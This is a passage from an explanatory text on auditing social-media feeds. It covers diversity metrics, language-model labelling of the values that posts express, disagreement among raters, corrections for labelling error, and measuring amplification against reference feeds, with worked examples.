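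A second study had the language model GPT-4 apply the rules, and its total scores for the 200 test posts correlated with the human totals at 0.75. The third study repeated the main comparison in June 2023 with 558 new participants. Animosity averaged 74.8 after the engagement-based feed, 69.0 after the feed ranked by human scores and 69.3 after the feed ranked by GPT-4's scores.

Changing a feed according to the score can change how people feel about the other party, at least immediately after they spend about seven minutes reading only about politics. But none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. This weakens the case for the score's predictive validity, because the score is supposed to cover that attitude. Jia and colleagues point out that earlier research also found this attitude hard to shift with short interventions, so the test may have been too short to change it.

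Animosity averaged 73.6 after the chronological feed, practically the same as after the feed designed to push high-scoring posts down. If the score captured what makes a feed harmful, the designed feed should have led to less animosity, unless the chronological one happened to put few high-scoring posts near the top. Jia and colleagues conclude that engagement-based ranking may be the main risk. An auditor could use their score to compare an engagement-based feed with an alternative, but a small difference in score between two feeds that don't rank by engagement would be weak evidence that one is better for democracy.

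### Five measures of news diversity

Jia and colleagues could assume that a lower score is better. With diversity in the news there is no such agreement, as Helberger's four theories of democracy showed. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures based on those theories, and the RADio framework later put them on a common scale:

- **Calibration** compares the topics, or the reading difficulty, of the recommended articles with those in the user's reading history.
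- **Fragmentation** compares the news events that two users see.
- **Activation** compares the emotional intensity of the recommended articles with that of all available articles.
- **Representation** compares the viewpoints in the recommended articles with those in all available articles.
- **Alternative Voices** compares the share of people from minority groups in the recommended articles with their share in all available articles.

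Each measure compares two distributions. *Q* describes the recommended list and *P* describes whatever the auditor compares it with. Since readers often stop before the end, an article at rank *r* counts with weight 1/*r*. The share of category *x* in the list is then

*Q*(*x*) = (sum of 1/*r* over articles in category *x*) ÷ (sum of 1/*r* over all articles in the list)

The distance between the distributions is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

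*D*(*P*, *Q*) = √( ½ Σₓ *P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σₓ *Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] )

where *M*(*x*) is the average of *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. The full version also mixes a trace of each distribution into the other to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a local news app has ten articles about a plan to build a mosque. Eight present objections, and two present the case of the worshippers who want it. The app recommends four articles in this order: objection, objection, worshippers, objection. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 2.083. The worshippers' article is third, so its share is 0.333 ÷ 2.083, or 16%, though it is one article in four. The list is 84% objections and 16% worshippers' case, while the supply is 80% and 20%. The averages are 82% and 18%, the sum under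 the root is about 0.002, and the distance is 0.04, which means the list closely matches the supply.

Whether the list should match the supply depends on the theory. Participatory theorists want viewpoints in proportion to how common they are, which here means 20% for the worshippers. Deliberative theorists want equal shares. Critical theorists want the proportions inverted, so the less common view gets 80%. The table gives the distance of three possible lists from each target, where W is an article presenting the worshippers' case and O is one presenting an objection.

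| List, from the top | Weighted share of worshippers' case | Distance from participatory target (20%) | Distance from deliberative target (50%) | Distance from critical target (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, O, W, O | 16% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| W, O, O, O | 48% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| W, W, O, O | 72% | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Each list comes closest to one target and misses the others. The first two lists can contain the same four articles, and moving one from third place to first turns a good participatory list into a good deliberative one. The RADio framework sets no liberal target for Representation, so a liberal auditor would use none of these columns and would look mainly at Calibration.

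The same reversal appears in the Microsoft data. The four personalised recommenders stayed closer to readers' past topics than random selection did (0.57 to 0.58 against 0.66), so they were better by liberal standards. By the standards of critical theory, a higher score on Alternative Voices is better, and random selection scored highest at 0.07, against about 0.04 for the personalised recommenders. Vrijenhoek and colleagues did not conclude that news should be recommended at random. Random selection does not favour minorities and should on average mirror the supply, so its higher score probably comes from chance variation in short lists.

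The formula also ignores direction. A list of four objections is at a distance of 0.33 from the supply of mosque articles, while the list that opens with the worshippers' case is at 0.25. An auditor who treated a large distance from the supply as good for minorities would prefer the list that leaves the worshippers out. Setting an explicit target, as in the table, avoids this problem.

The supply can also be skewed. If the newspaper had never published the worshippers' case, a list of only objections would match the supply perfectly. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing with an outside standard, such as other publishers' output or the distribution of parties in government, but this requires another judgement about whose distribution is right.

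A measure's name does not reliably show what it measures. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), Alternative Voices compares how the recommended articles frame their subjects with how the articles in the user's history do, regardless of who is speaking in them. That study also switched off the rank weights. An auditor therefore could not compare its scores with those from the Microsoft data, even though they share a name and a scale. *D-RDW* (2025) makes its scores easier to judge by printing them next to the target values that its chosen norm implies.

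### When a dispute about metrics is a dispute about values

Jacobs and Wallach argue that people often disagree about values while appearing to disagree about mathematics. Their main example is COMPAS, software used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company replied that it was fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards if the two groups reoffend at different rates. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and the technical argument hid this from the people most affected.

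The mosque articles could produce the same kind of argument. A publisher that reports a distance of 0.04 and an auditor who reports 0.57 may have used the same list, formula and labels, but one compared the list with a target of 20% and the other with a target of 80%. More precise measurement would not resolve that difference. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of target to the media organisation, in discussion with its editors, engineers and managers. That makes sense for a newspaper evaluating itself, but an outside audit that let the publisher choose would have the same weakness as one based on a company's own promises. The auditor could instead ask a citizens' panel how prominent the worshippers' case should be, which its members can answer without knowing what a divergence is.

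## Labelling the values that posts express

Three hundred volunteers who each see 100 posts a day produce 900,000 posts in a month. Few auditors could pay people to read them all, so researchers now use language models to read most of them. The models score posts for value expression, the extent to which a post conveys support for a given value. The GPT-4 scores for anti-democratic attitudes were an early example that covered one political construct. Later work has extended the method to dozens of values and found that people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

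### From a definition to a score

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, labelled posts from X for all 19 of Schwartz's values. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. For each post, the model received:

- a short definition of every value
- an instruction to rate each value from 0 to 6, where 1 means that the post reflects the value a little and 6 that it reflects it strongly
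- two posts that the researchers had scored by hand
- the post itself, with its images and the titles and descriptions of any links

One hand-scored example, a post reporting the shooting of people carrying white flags, scores 6 for caring, 5 for equality, 3 for tolerance and 0 for every other value. The model rates all 19 values at once because Schwartz's theory treats them as related. For a reply, the researchers averaged the scores of all the posts in the conversation, so a cruel post affects the score of a kind reply to it. The model also has no information about who wrote a post, although a joke about imams may mean something different from an imam than from a campaigner against his mosque.

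On this scale, a score of 0 can mean either that a post has nothing to do with the value or that it contradicts it. A cake recipe and a demand to close a mosque would both get 0 for tolerance, so an auditor who averaged the scores could not tell a feed full of recipes from a feed full of such demands.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) solved this problem when they labelled Reddit arguments for *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*. They used a separate mark for a value that a comment doesn't touch, 0 for a value it opposes, and 1 or 2 for weak or strong support. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) took a third approach when they screened posts for human raters. Their instruction counted a value as reflected whether the post supported or opposed it, so the demand to close the mosque could have scored 6 for tolerance,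 while a different instruction could have put it at the other end of the scale.

### A library of value classifiers

An auditor's criterion may not be among Schwartz's 19 values. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a library of 78 classifiers, each of which labels one value as absent (0), weakly present (1) or strongly present (2) in a post. They started with 145 values from six published systems. Three of the systems came from psychology and three from research on online platforms, including the list by Stray and colleagues.

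The researchers first removed values that a single post cannot show, such as "control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. They also removed values that depend mainly on personal taste. The remaining 111 needed definitions a model could apply, so the researchers cut references to particular platforms but otherwise kept the original wording. Finally, they labelled posts from the feeds of 100 X users and merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more.

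The first step removes feed-level properties that an audit may need to measure. For example, a classifier that reads one post at a time can't detect that a feed never shows anyone from a religious minority, so an audit needs feed-level measures, such as those in the RADio framework, to detect this. The last step risks merging distinct values because it relies on the model's own labels. If the model confuses two values, their labels will correlate and the library will list them as one.

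Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of the values, two from each system, on 30 posts per value, with five human raters for each post. In 81.2% of cases, the model agreed with the raters' average on whether a value was present, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. On the 0-to-2 scale, its labels differed from the human average by 0.45 on average, while a single rater differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. An auditor who picked one of the unchecked values would have to repeat this test.

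The library's main purpose is to let people rearrange their own feeds with a browser extension. In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library to a single value system. In an experiment with 257 people, the values on offer affected what people seemed to want. Participants could weight each value from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). Equality averaged 0.50 among people offered only the value system it came from, but 0.07 among people offered the whole library. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice replaced equality with more specific values, such as compassion or tolerance. If so, an auditor who surveys users about one broad value at a time may overstate how much they care about it.

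### Checking the labels against an average

Researchers usually test a labeller by comparing its scores with people's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. They treated the average human rating of each post as the consensus and calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from that consensus on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's error was 0.95. The human raters' error was 1.07 when each was compared with the average of the other raters of the same post. By this measure, the model predicted the consensus better than one randomly chosen person.

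The model's advantage over individual raters varies between values. For tolerance, the model's error was 0.95 and the raters' was 1.20. For personal security, the model did worse, with an error of 0.63 compared with 0.46. It also did slightly worse for stimulation and achievement. The paper's text lists hedonism as another weak point, but its table shows a lower error for the model than for the raters on that value.

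Even a useless labeller can have a small average error, because most posts express few values. In the annotations from which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues took their posts, human raters gave dominance (power over people) an average of 0.37 on most posts and 0.47 on the smaller group that an earlier screening had picked out for dominance. A labeller that gave every post 0 for dominance would therefore be wrong by a little under 0.4 on average. GPT-4o's error was 0.60 and the individual raters' was 0.63. Those two errors come from a slightly different set of posts, but the gap is large enough to make the comparison with individuals a weak test for rare values. It would help if researchers also reported the error of an all-zero labeller.

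### Can people recognise a feed ranked by a value?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the labels in use. They ranked posts by a weighted sum of their value scores:

score(*i*) = Σᵥ *w*ᵥ × *r*ᵢᵥ

where *r*ᵢᵥ is the label of post *i* for value *v*, from 0 to 6, and *w*ᵥ is the weight of that value, from −1 to 1. The structure is the same as in engagement-based ranking, with value labels in place of predicted actions. Suppose a user gives tolerance a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −0.5. A post with 4 for tolerance and 0 for dominance scores 4. A post with 5 for tolerance and 4 for dominance scores only 3 and appears lower.

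In the first experiment, 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own For You feeds. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which identified the values each person held most strongly. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. X's algorithm had ordered one, and the other began with the posts that scored highest on one of the participant's top values. Both drew on the same pool of roughly 270 posts. Participants had to choose the feed with more content reflecting that value.

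Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, where guessing would give 50%, and 52 of the 141 were right all four times. For tolerance, the figure was 81.8%, but only 11 people faced that question. For interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting others, they did no better than chance, at 47.1%. Some labels may be worse than others, but some values are also harder to explain to participants, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

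In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could change up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 weights. They then tried to recognise their own ranking when the researchers applied it to new posts, and succeeded in 63.4% of rounds. The rate was 72.6% for those who had changed one weight and 61.5% for those who had changed several. Among the latter, changing more weights made no significant difference.

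Participants might have succeeded just by recognising X's usual mix of posts and choosing the other feed. To check this, the researchers ran a smaller test with 69 new people, replacing X's feed with the same pool of posts in random order. People with one slider were right in 71.1% of rounds and those with all 19 in 69.4%, so familiarity with X's ranking does not explain the result.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels are meaningful to ordinary users, but an audit needs more accurate labels. A feed of the 20 highest-scoring posts out of 270 contains the clearest cases, and a few wrong labels among them would hardly change the overall impression. An auditor counting the hostile posts in a feed has to label the unclear ones correctly too.

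Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also used the labels to describe what X had been showing people. They added up the scores in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. Values with a personal focus had an average strength of 4.14, compared with 1.55 for values with a social focus. Hedonism scored highest at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. This fits the common complaint that engagement-based ranking favours short-term, individual values. But users of X may post more about pleasure and novelty than about duty, and the totals alone can't be used to separate what people post from what the algorithm promotes.

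### Why people disagree about the same post

The human ratings in these checks came from the study by Epstein and colleagues, whose findings are much less reassuring. They collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X and selected a set in which rarer values would appear often enough to study. Another 1,079 Americans completed a short training course, passed a test, and then rated 30 posts each for Schwartz's 19 values. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with each annotation covering all 19 values.

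The raters still disagreed a great deal. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone thought it strongly expressed concern for equality and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Another post reported that an American football player had thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw gratitude to people who had supported him, while another saw a story about his success. One rater considered a warning about a solar storm caring because it told people what was coming, while another was reminded of the beauty of the northern lights.

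Some of the disagreement among raters is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security but not tolerance, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict how much of it they saw in posts. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility, hedonism and several other values. Hiring more careful raters would not remove differences like these.

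Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings order the 19 values for each post. A result of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average correlation between an individual rater and five alternatives.

| Compared with an individual rater | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as supplied | 0.165 |
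| Another rater | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after extra training on average ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The absolute correlations understate agreement. If two raters each see a trace of only one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05 even though they agree on the other 17. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the calculation. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the correlations with one another rather than judging them alone. In that comparison, an off-the-shelf model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

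The extra training used the average ratings of the 600 posts on which raters had agreed most. To personalise the labels, the researchers asked each participant to rate 25 further combinations of a post and a value, chosen because people in a pilot study had disagreed about them most. For each value, a statistical model combined the person's 25 answers with the trained GPT-4o's labels to predict how that person would rate a new post.

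Personalisation raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, but about three-quarters of the total improvement over the original GPT-4o came from training it on ordinary averages of human ratings. Epstein and colleagues call for a paradigm shift towards personal labels, though their results suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should start by training the model on averaged ratings.

### How both results can hold

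Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that GPT-4o was closer to the human consensus than individual people were. Epstein and colleagues found that it agreed with individuals less than they agreed with one another. The two studies share most of their authors and draw on the same annotations, so it may look as if one of them must be wrong. An invented example shows how both can be right. Two readers and a model rate a post for three values:

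| | Tolerance | Caring | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reader B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Model | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The two readers use the scale differently. Their scores differ by 3 points on tolerance, 3 on caring and 0 on humility, an average difference of 2. The model's scores differ from the readers' average by 1.5, 1.5 and 1, an average of about 1.3, so the model is closer to the readers' average than the readers are to each other. But both readers rank tolerance first, caring second and humility third, so their rank correlation is 1. The model ranks caring first, and its rank correlation with each reader is 0.5.

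The apparent conflict has two causes. An average lies between people's ratings, so a model with moderate scores can be close to it without matching anyone's judgement. Absolute error also depends on how high the scores are, while rank correlation depends only on their order. Epstein and colleagues report both kinds of result for one model. Their trained GPT-4o had an error of 0.763 against the consensus, compared with 1.113 for individuals, but its correlation with individual raters was only 0.294. The prompts may also have contributed, since Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o two scored examples and Epstein and colleagues say theirs worked without any.

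A low error against readers' average ratings is some evidence that the labels match how a typical group of readers would score a feed, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a particular Muslim reader would find a particular post contemptuous.

### When no single label is right

Some disagreement comes from vague questions, and an auditor can reduce it by asking narrower ones. "Does this post demand that Muslims be excluded from jobs or housing?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How strongly does this post express tolerance?" Offering fewer answer options also helps. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh first distinguished weak from strong support for a value, then merged the two because people differ so much over fine gradations. Merging may put a sneer and a threat in the same category, so an auditor of contempt should keep threats separate.

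The remaining disagreement is about how to read the post, and the auditor has to decide whose reading counts. Personalised labels, which follow each user's own perception, suit a user who wants to change their own feed, because only that user has to be satisfied. In an audit of tolerance, they could hide the problem. Suppose a post says that the worshippers at the mosque breed like rats, and its readers find this funny rather than contemptuous. Using personalised labels, the auditor would record that these readers had seen no contempt, and the feed would score better as contempt became more widely accepted in the town.

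An auditor could use the same technique to estimate how the worshippers themselves would read the posts. The auditor would put calibration questions to a sample of them, predict how each would read every post, and average the predictions. Epstein and colleagues did not test their method on a religious minority, so the auditor would need to check that it works for this group. The auditor would also need to justify using the worshippers' readings. There is a strong case for doing so if the criterion concerns harm to them, but a sample of the whole population is more suitable if it concerns what a reasonable member of the public would consider contempt. The panel that set the criterion could also decide whose readings to use.

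Sometimes the auditor can compare feeds without choosing what share of readers must find a post contemptuous for it to count. If one feed has more posts than another that at least a quarter of readers find contemptuous, and also has more when the threshold is half or three-quarters, it is the worse feed whichever of these thresholds the auditor prefers. If the order of the feeds changes with the threshold, the auditor should publish all three comparisons, because a single majority label would hide the fact that the result depends on how many readers have to object.

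### How label errors distort a count

Suppose the auditor has settled whose labels count and has trained a model to imitate them. The model will still make mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Its sensitivity is the share of hostile posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves alone. Let these be 0.80 and 0.95. If the model flags 10% of a feed, a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the true share:

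true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7%

In a feed of 10,000 posts, this means 667 are hostile and the model finds 533 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,333, or 467 posts, so nearly half of the 1,000 flagged posts are false alarms. An auditor who reported that 10% of posts were hostile would overstate the true share, 6.7%, by half.

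A mean error such as 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 6 can't go into this formula. The auditor has to choose the score at which a post counts as hostile and then measure sensitivity and specificity at that point. Small errors in those two figures can change the corrected share considerably. It falls to 4.1% if specificity is 0.93 instead of 0.95, and rises to 9.1% if it is 0.97. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, estimated its classifier's specificity from 94 cases, so few that chance alone could easily produce an error of two percentage points. The study therefore recalculated its results 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and reported the spread, a sensible precaution for an audit too.

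False alarms matter most when the content is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a million views include 1,000 views of such posts. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views, that adds 999 false alarms, and the measured share is 0.19%, nearly double the true share.

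Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction once the rate of false alarms reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. In the hostile-posts example, the false-alarm rate is half the measured share, so the correction is needed. Dobi and colleagues also treat a sudden rise in the figure as suspect until they have relabelled the same posts and had experts examine the most influential ones, reasoning that label errors tend to push the figure up when violations are rare. An outside auditor should check sudden falls just as carefully, because a labeller that has begun to miss hostile posts will make a feed seem to improve.

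Label errors can make two equally hostile feeds appear different. Suppose 6% of the posts in each feed are hostile and the model finds 80% of them in both. One feed contains many angry but harmless posts, which the model sometimes flags by mistake, so its specificity there is 0.95. In the calmer feed it is 0.98. The model will flag 9.5% of the first feed and 6.7% of the second. Applying one correction to both would not remove the gap, because the formula is valid only if the error rates are the same in both feeds.

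The auditor therefore needs people to label a random sample from each feed. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation posts by the same method as the posts they measure, so that widely seen posts have the right weight in the estimated error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the standard correction with several alternatives, including prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method subtracts the average difference between model and human labels in the random sample from the model's overall figure. If the model flags 10% of a feed, and its rate in the sample is 3.3 percentage points higher than people's, the estimate is again 6.7%. The method does not require the model to be equally accurate on every kind of post.

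All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so the result can depend heavily on whose labels are used. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) studied Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and its model labelled 23.3% of them as educational. Correcting this with the study's reference labels gave 19.5%. Using only the first annotator's labels gave 12.7%, and using only the second annotator's gave 24.0%. The first annotator had put far more posts in the "other or unclear" category. If the worshippers and their neighbours disagreed as much about posts on the mosque as these annotators did about posts on cryptocurrency, one feed could have two corrected shares of hostile posts, one nearly twice the other. An auditor has to choose whose labels count before doing the calculation, because an auditor who has seen both figures will be tempted to pick the more convenient one.

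## Comparing a feed with a reference feed

Suppose an auditor's corrected count shows that 6.7% of the posts in a month of feeds are hostile to Muslims. The auditor still doesn't know how much of this the recommender caused. The town may be having a bitter dispute, or the users may follow hostile accounts, and in either case almost any system would show them hostile posts. To isolate the system's contribution, the auditor needs a reference feed, which is a second feed for the same users at the same time, with posts chosen in some other way.

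Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that a recommendation depends on the algorithm, its training data and the user's history. Their example is an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Her feed would score low on a diversity measure, even though her own choices made it narrow.

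### What each reference feed takes for granted

Most auditors use a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows as the reference. X users can switch to such a feed, so it is a real alternative. But this comparison assumes that the ranking algorithm has not influenced whom people follow or what authors write, which becomes less plausible over time. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn which posts it ranks highly. If years of engagement-based ranking have made authors more hostile, the chronological feed will contain more hostility too, and the comparison will understate the algorithm's effect.

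Drawing the reference feed at random from the followed accounts' posts removes a chronological feed's preference for recent posts. Cen and colleagues use this method as their default. Using it means assuming that people who follow an account consent to everything it posts. Like a chronological feed, it favours accounts that post often, unless the auditor first draws an account and then one of its posts.

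An auditor who ranks posts by users' stated preferences doesn't have to treat following an account as approval of everything it posts. But the auditor has to assume that users' answers are a good standard, even for posts that harm other people. This method also works only for posts that users have rated, which are usually few.

An earlier version of the system is the best reference for judging a particular change. Facebook could have run its 2017 and 2018 formulas on the same users and posts to isolate the effect of the new weights. Using this reference means accepting the old version, so small changes can add up unnoticed. For example, 12 updates that each raise exposure to hostile content by 2% would raise it by 27% in total, though no single update would look alarming. Outsiders can rarely use this reference because they cannot run an old version on today's posts.

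### Amplification

Amplification is the extra exposure that a type of content gets in the audited feed compared with the reference feed. For a category *x*, such as hostile posts, the simplest measure is

amplification(*x*) = *s*_A(*x*) − *s*_R(*x*)

where *s*_A(*x*) is the category's share of the audited feed and *s*_R(*x*) is its share of the reference feed. If 60 of 1,000 posts in the audited feeds are hostile and 40 of 1,000 in the chronological feeds are, amplification is 2 percentage points. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which here is 1.5. For a value score, the auditor replaces the shares with averages.

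A positive result means the system shows more of something than the reference does, not that the amount is too high. A feed with 60 hostile posts has negative amplification if the reference has 80, but the worshippers may still consider 60 far too many.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues measured amplification on Twitter, and in 2025 they published the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feeds. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Some users took part up to four times, and the study produced 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

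Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

Participants saw hostility towards the other side in 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feeds and 11.6% in the engagement-based ones, an amplification of 3.1 percentage points. That is 0.24 standard deviations, measured across users' chronological feeds. Partisanship was also amplified by 0.24, and anger by 0.47. After reading tweets from the engagement-based feed, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

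Participants' own politics could have affected these ratings, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets. It labelled fewer tweets as hostile in both feeds, 6.3% and 9.2%, but the gap was again about 3 points. A labeller that is too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison less than a single count, as long as it treats both feeds alike.

An auditor who valued contact across political lines would reach a more mixed verdict. For left-leaning users, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 16% in the engagement-based feed. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% in both feeds. The algorithm increased left-leaning users' contact with the other side but also increased hostility overall.

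The researchers next built a feed from stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that the user had rated. They broke ties at random or, in a variant, in favour of tweets without hostility. The table shows how the choice of reference affects the result for the same engagement-based feed, in which 11.6% of tweets were hostile.

| Reference feed | Hostile tweets | Amplification | Ratio |
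|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 8.5% | 3.1 points | 1.4 |
| Stated preference | 9.3% | 2.3 points | 1.2 |
| Stated preference, ties broken against hostility | 5.4% | 6.2 points | 2.1 |

The feed of tweets that people said they wanted was slightly more hostile than the chronological one. It was less hostile than the engagement-based feed almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both. People object to hostility mainly when it targets them, so their stated preferences are a poor reference for an audit of tolerance.

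Users did not report being worse off with the variant that used the different tie-break. They wanted to see nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so the researchers often had more than ten to choose from and could leave out hostile ones without adding unwanted ones. But they had only about 20 tweets in total, half of them from Twitter's own engagement-based ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

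A reference feed can mislead an auditor. Reuters appeared 532 times in Twitter's chronological feeds and 14 times in its engagement-based ones. Milli and colleagues think this is probably because news outlets post constantly, which fills a chronological feed but helps them little in an engagement-based one. An auditor who wanted citizens to be well informed might instead conclude that Twitter was suppressing news.

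The choice between difference and ratio matters here too. The US president's official account appeared 206 times in the chronological feeds and 295 times in the engagement-based ones, while an account called @stillgray went from 18 to 107. Both gained 89 appearances, but the first ratio is 1.4 and the second is 5.9. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, stood out on both measures, with 151 appearances in the chronological feeds and 1,387 in the engagement-based ones. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had deployed code to boost his tweets, which he denied. The counts are consistent with the report, but also with an algorithm that gave him no special treatment and had learned how often people react to him.

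### Which values X amplifies

The same approach works for a whole list of values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the posts for Schwartz's 19 values, then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to gain exposure in the For You feed.

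With the supply of posts held fixed, the algorithm most strongly boosted posts that expressed conservation values, such as conformity to rules, societal security and tradition (regression coefficient 0.133). It slightly boosted openness to change (0.034) and reduced self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054), the group that includes caring, equality and tolerance. Hedonism and stimulation ranked highest in the earlier totals for X, which did not hold supply fixed.

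Epstein and colleagues also compared these results with users' stated values. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average rank correlation of 0.302 with the user's own, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation for the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. The Republican figure was 0.037 in a repeat of the study.

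Replies may explain the gap. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to did not, on average, match theirs, and X weights replies heavily. The evidence for this is thin, because replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement and the labelled engagement came from just 149 people. The study also covers only followed accounts. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 43% of the tweets in the engagement-based feeds came from accounts the reader did not follow, and an audit of tolerance would need to include such posts.

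### A pass-or-fail test for two feeds

These studies average over hundreds of people. Cen and colleagues, who favour user-driven standards partly on free-speech grounds, wanted a test that gives a verdict on each user's feed. Their auditor needs the platform's algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a set of test users, who can be synthetic. The auditor also chooses a statistical model with *r* parameters to describe the posts in a feed, and a false-alarm rate α. The test then proceeds as follows:

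1. Set the threshold τ = (2/*m*) × χ²ᵣ(1 − α), where *m* is the number of posts in each feed. The second factor comes from standard tables. It is the value that a chi-squared variable with *r* degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α.
2. Take one test user and run both algorithms on the same input, meaning the same history and available posts.
3. Toss a coin to decide which feed to label *Z*′ and which *Z*″.
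4. Fit the model to each feed by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the observed posts most probable. Call the results θ′ and θ″.
5. Calculate the squared distance (θ′ − θ″)ᵀ *I*(θ′) (θ′ − θ″), and calculate it again with *I*(θ″) in place of *I*(θ′).
6. Fail the platform if either result is at least τ. Otherwise move on to the next user, and pass the platform if no user produces a failure.

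The symbol *I* stands for Fisher information, which measures how much can be learned about the parameters from a single post. If hostility scores vary widely within a feed, one post is a poor guide to the average, so the information is low and a given gap between averages gets less weight. The coin toss cannot change the verdict, because step 5 weights the distance by both feeds' information. The toss reflects the idea behind the test that someone who doesn't know which feed is which should be unable to tell them apart.

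The threshold follows from sampling error. A fitted parameter has a variance of about 1/(*m* × *I*) around its true value. The difference between two independent fits has twice that variance, hence the 2/*m*.

Suppose the model has one parameter, the average hostility score, and the scores have a variance of 1. The Fisher information is then 1, and both distances in step 5 equal the squared difference between the averages. With 50 posts and α = 5%, the chi-squared value is 3.84 and the threshold is (2/50) × 3.84 = 0.154. The platform therefore fails if the averages differ by about √0.154 = 0.39 or more. With 500 posts, the threshold is 0.0154, and a difference of about 0.12 is enough to fail. Longer feeds therefore fail on smaller differences, whether or not those differences matter.

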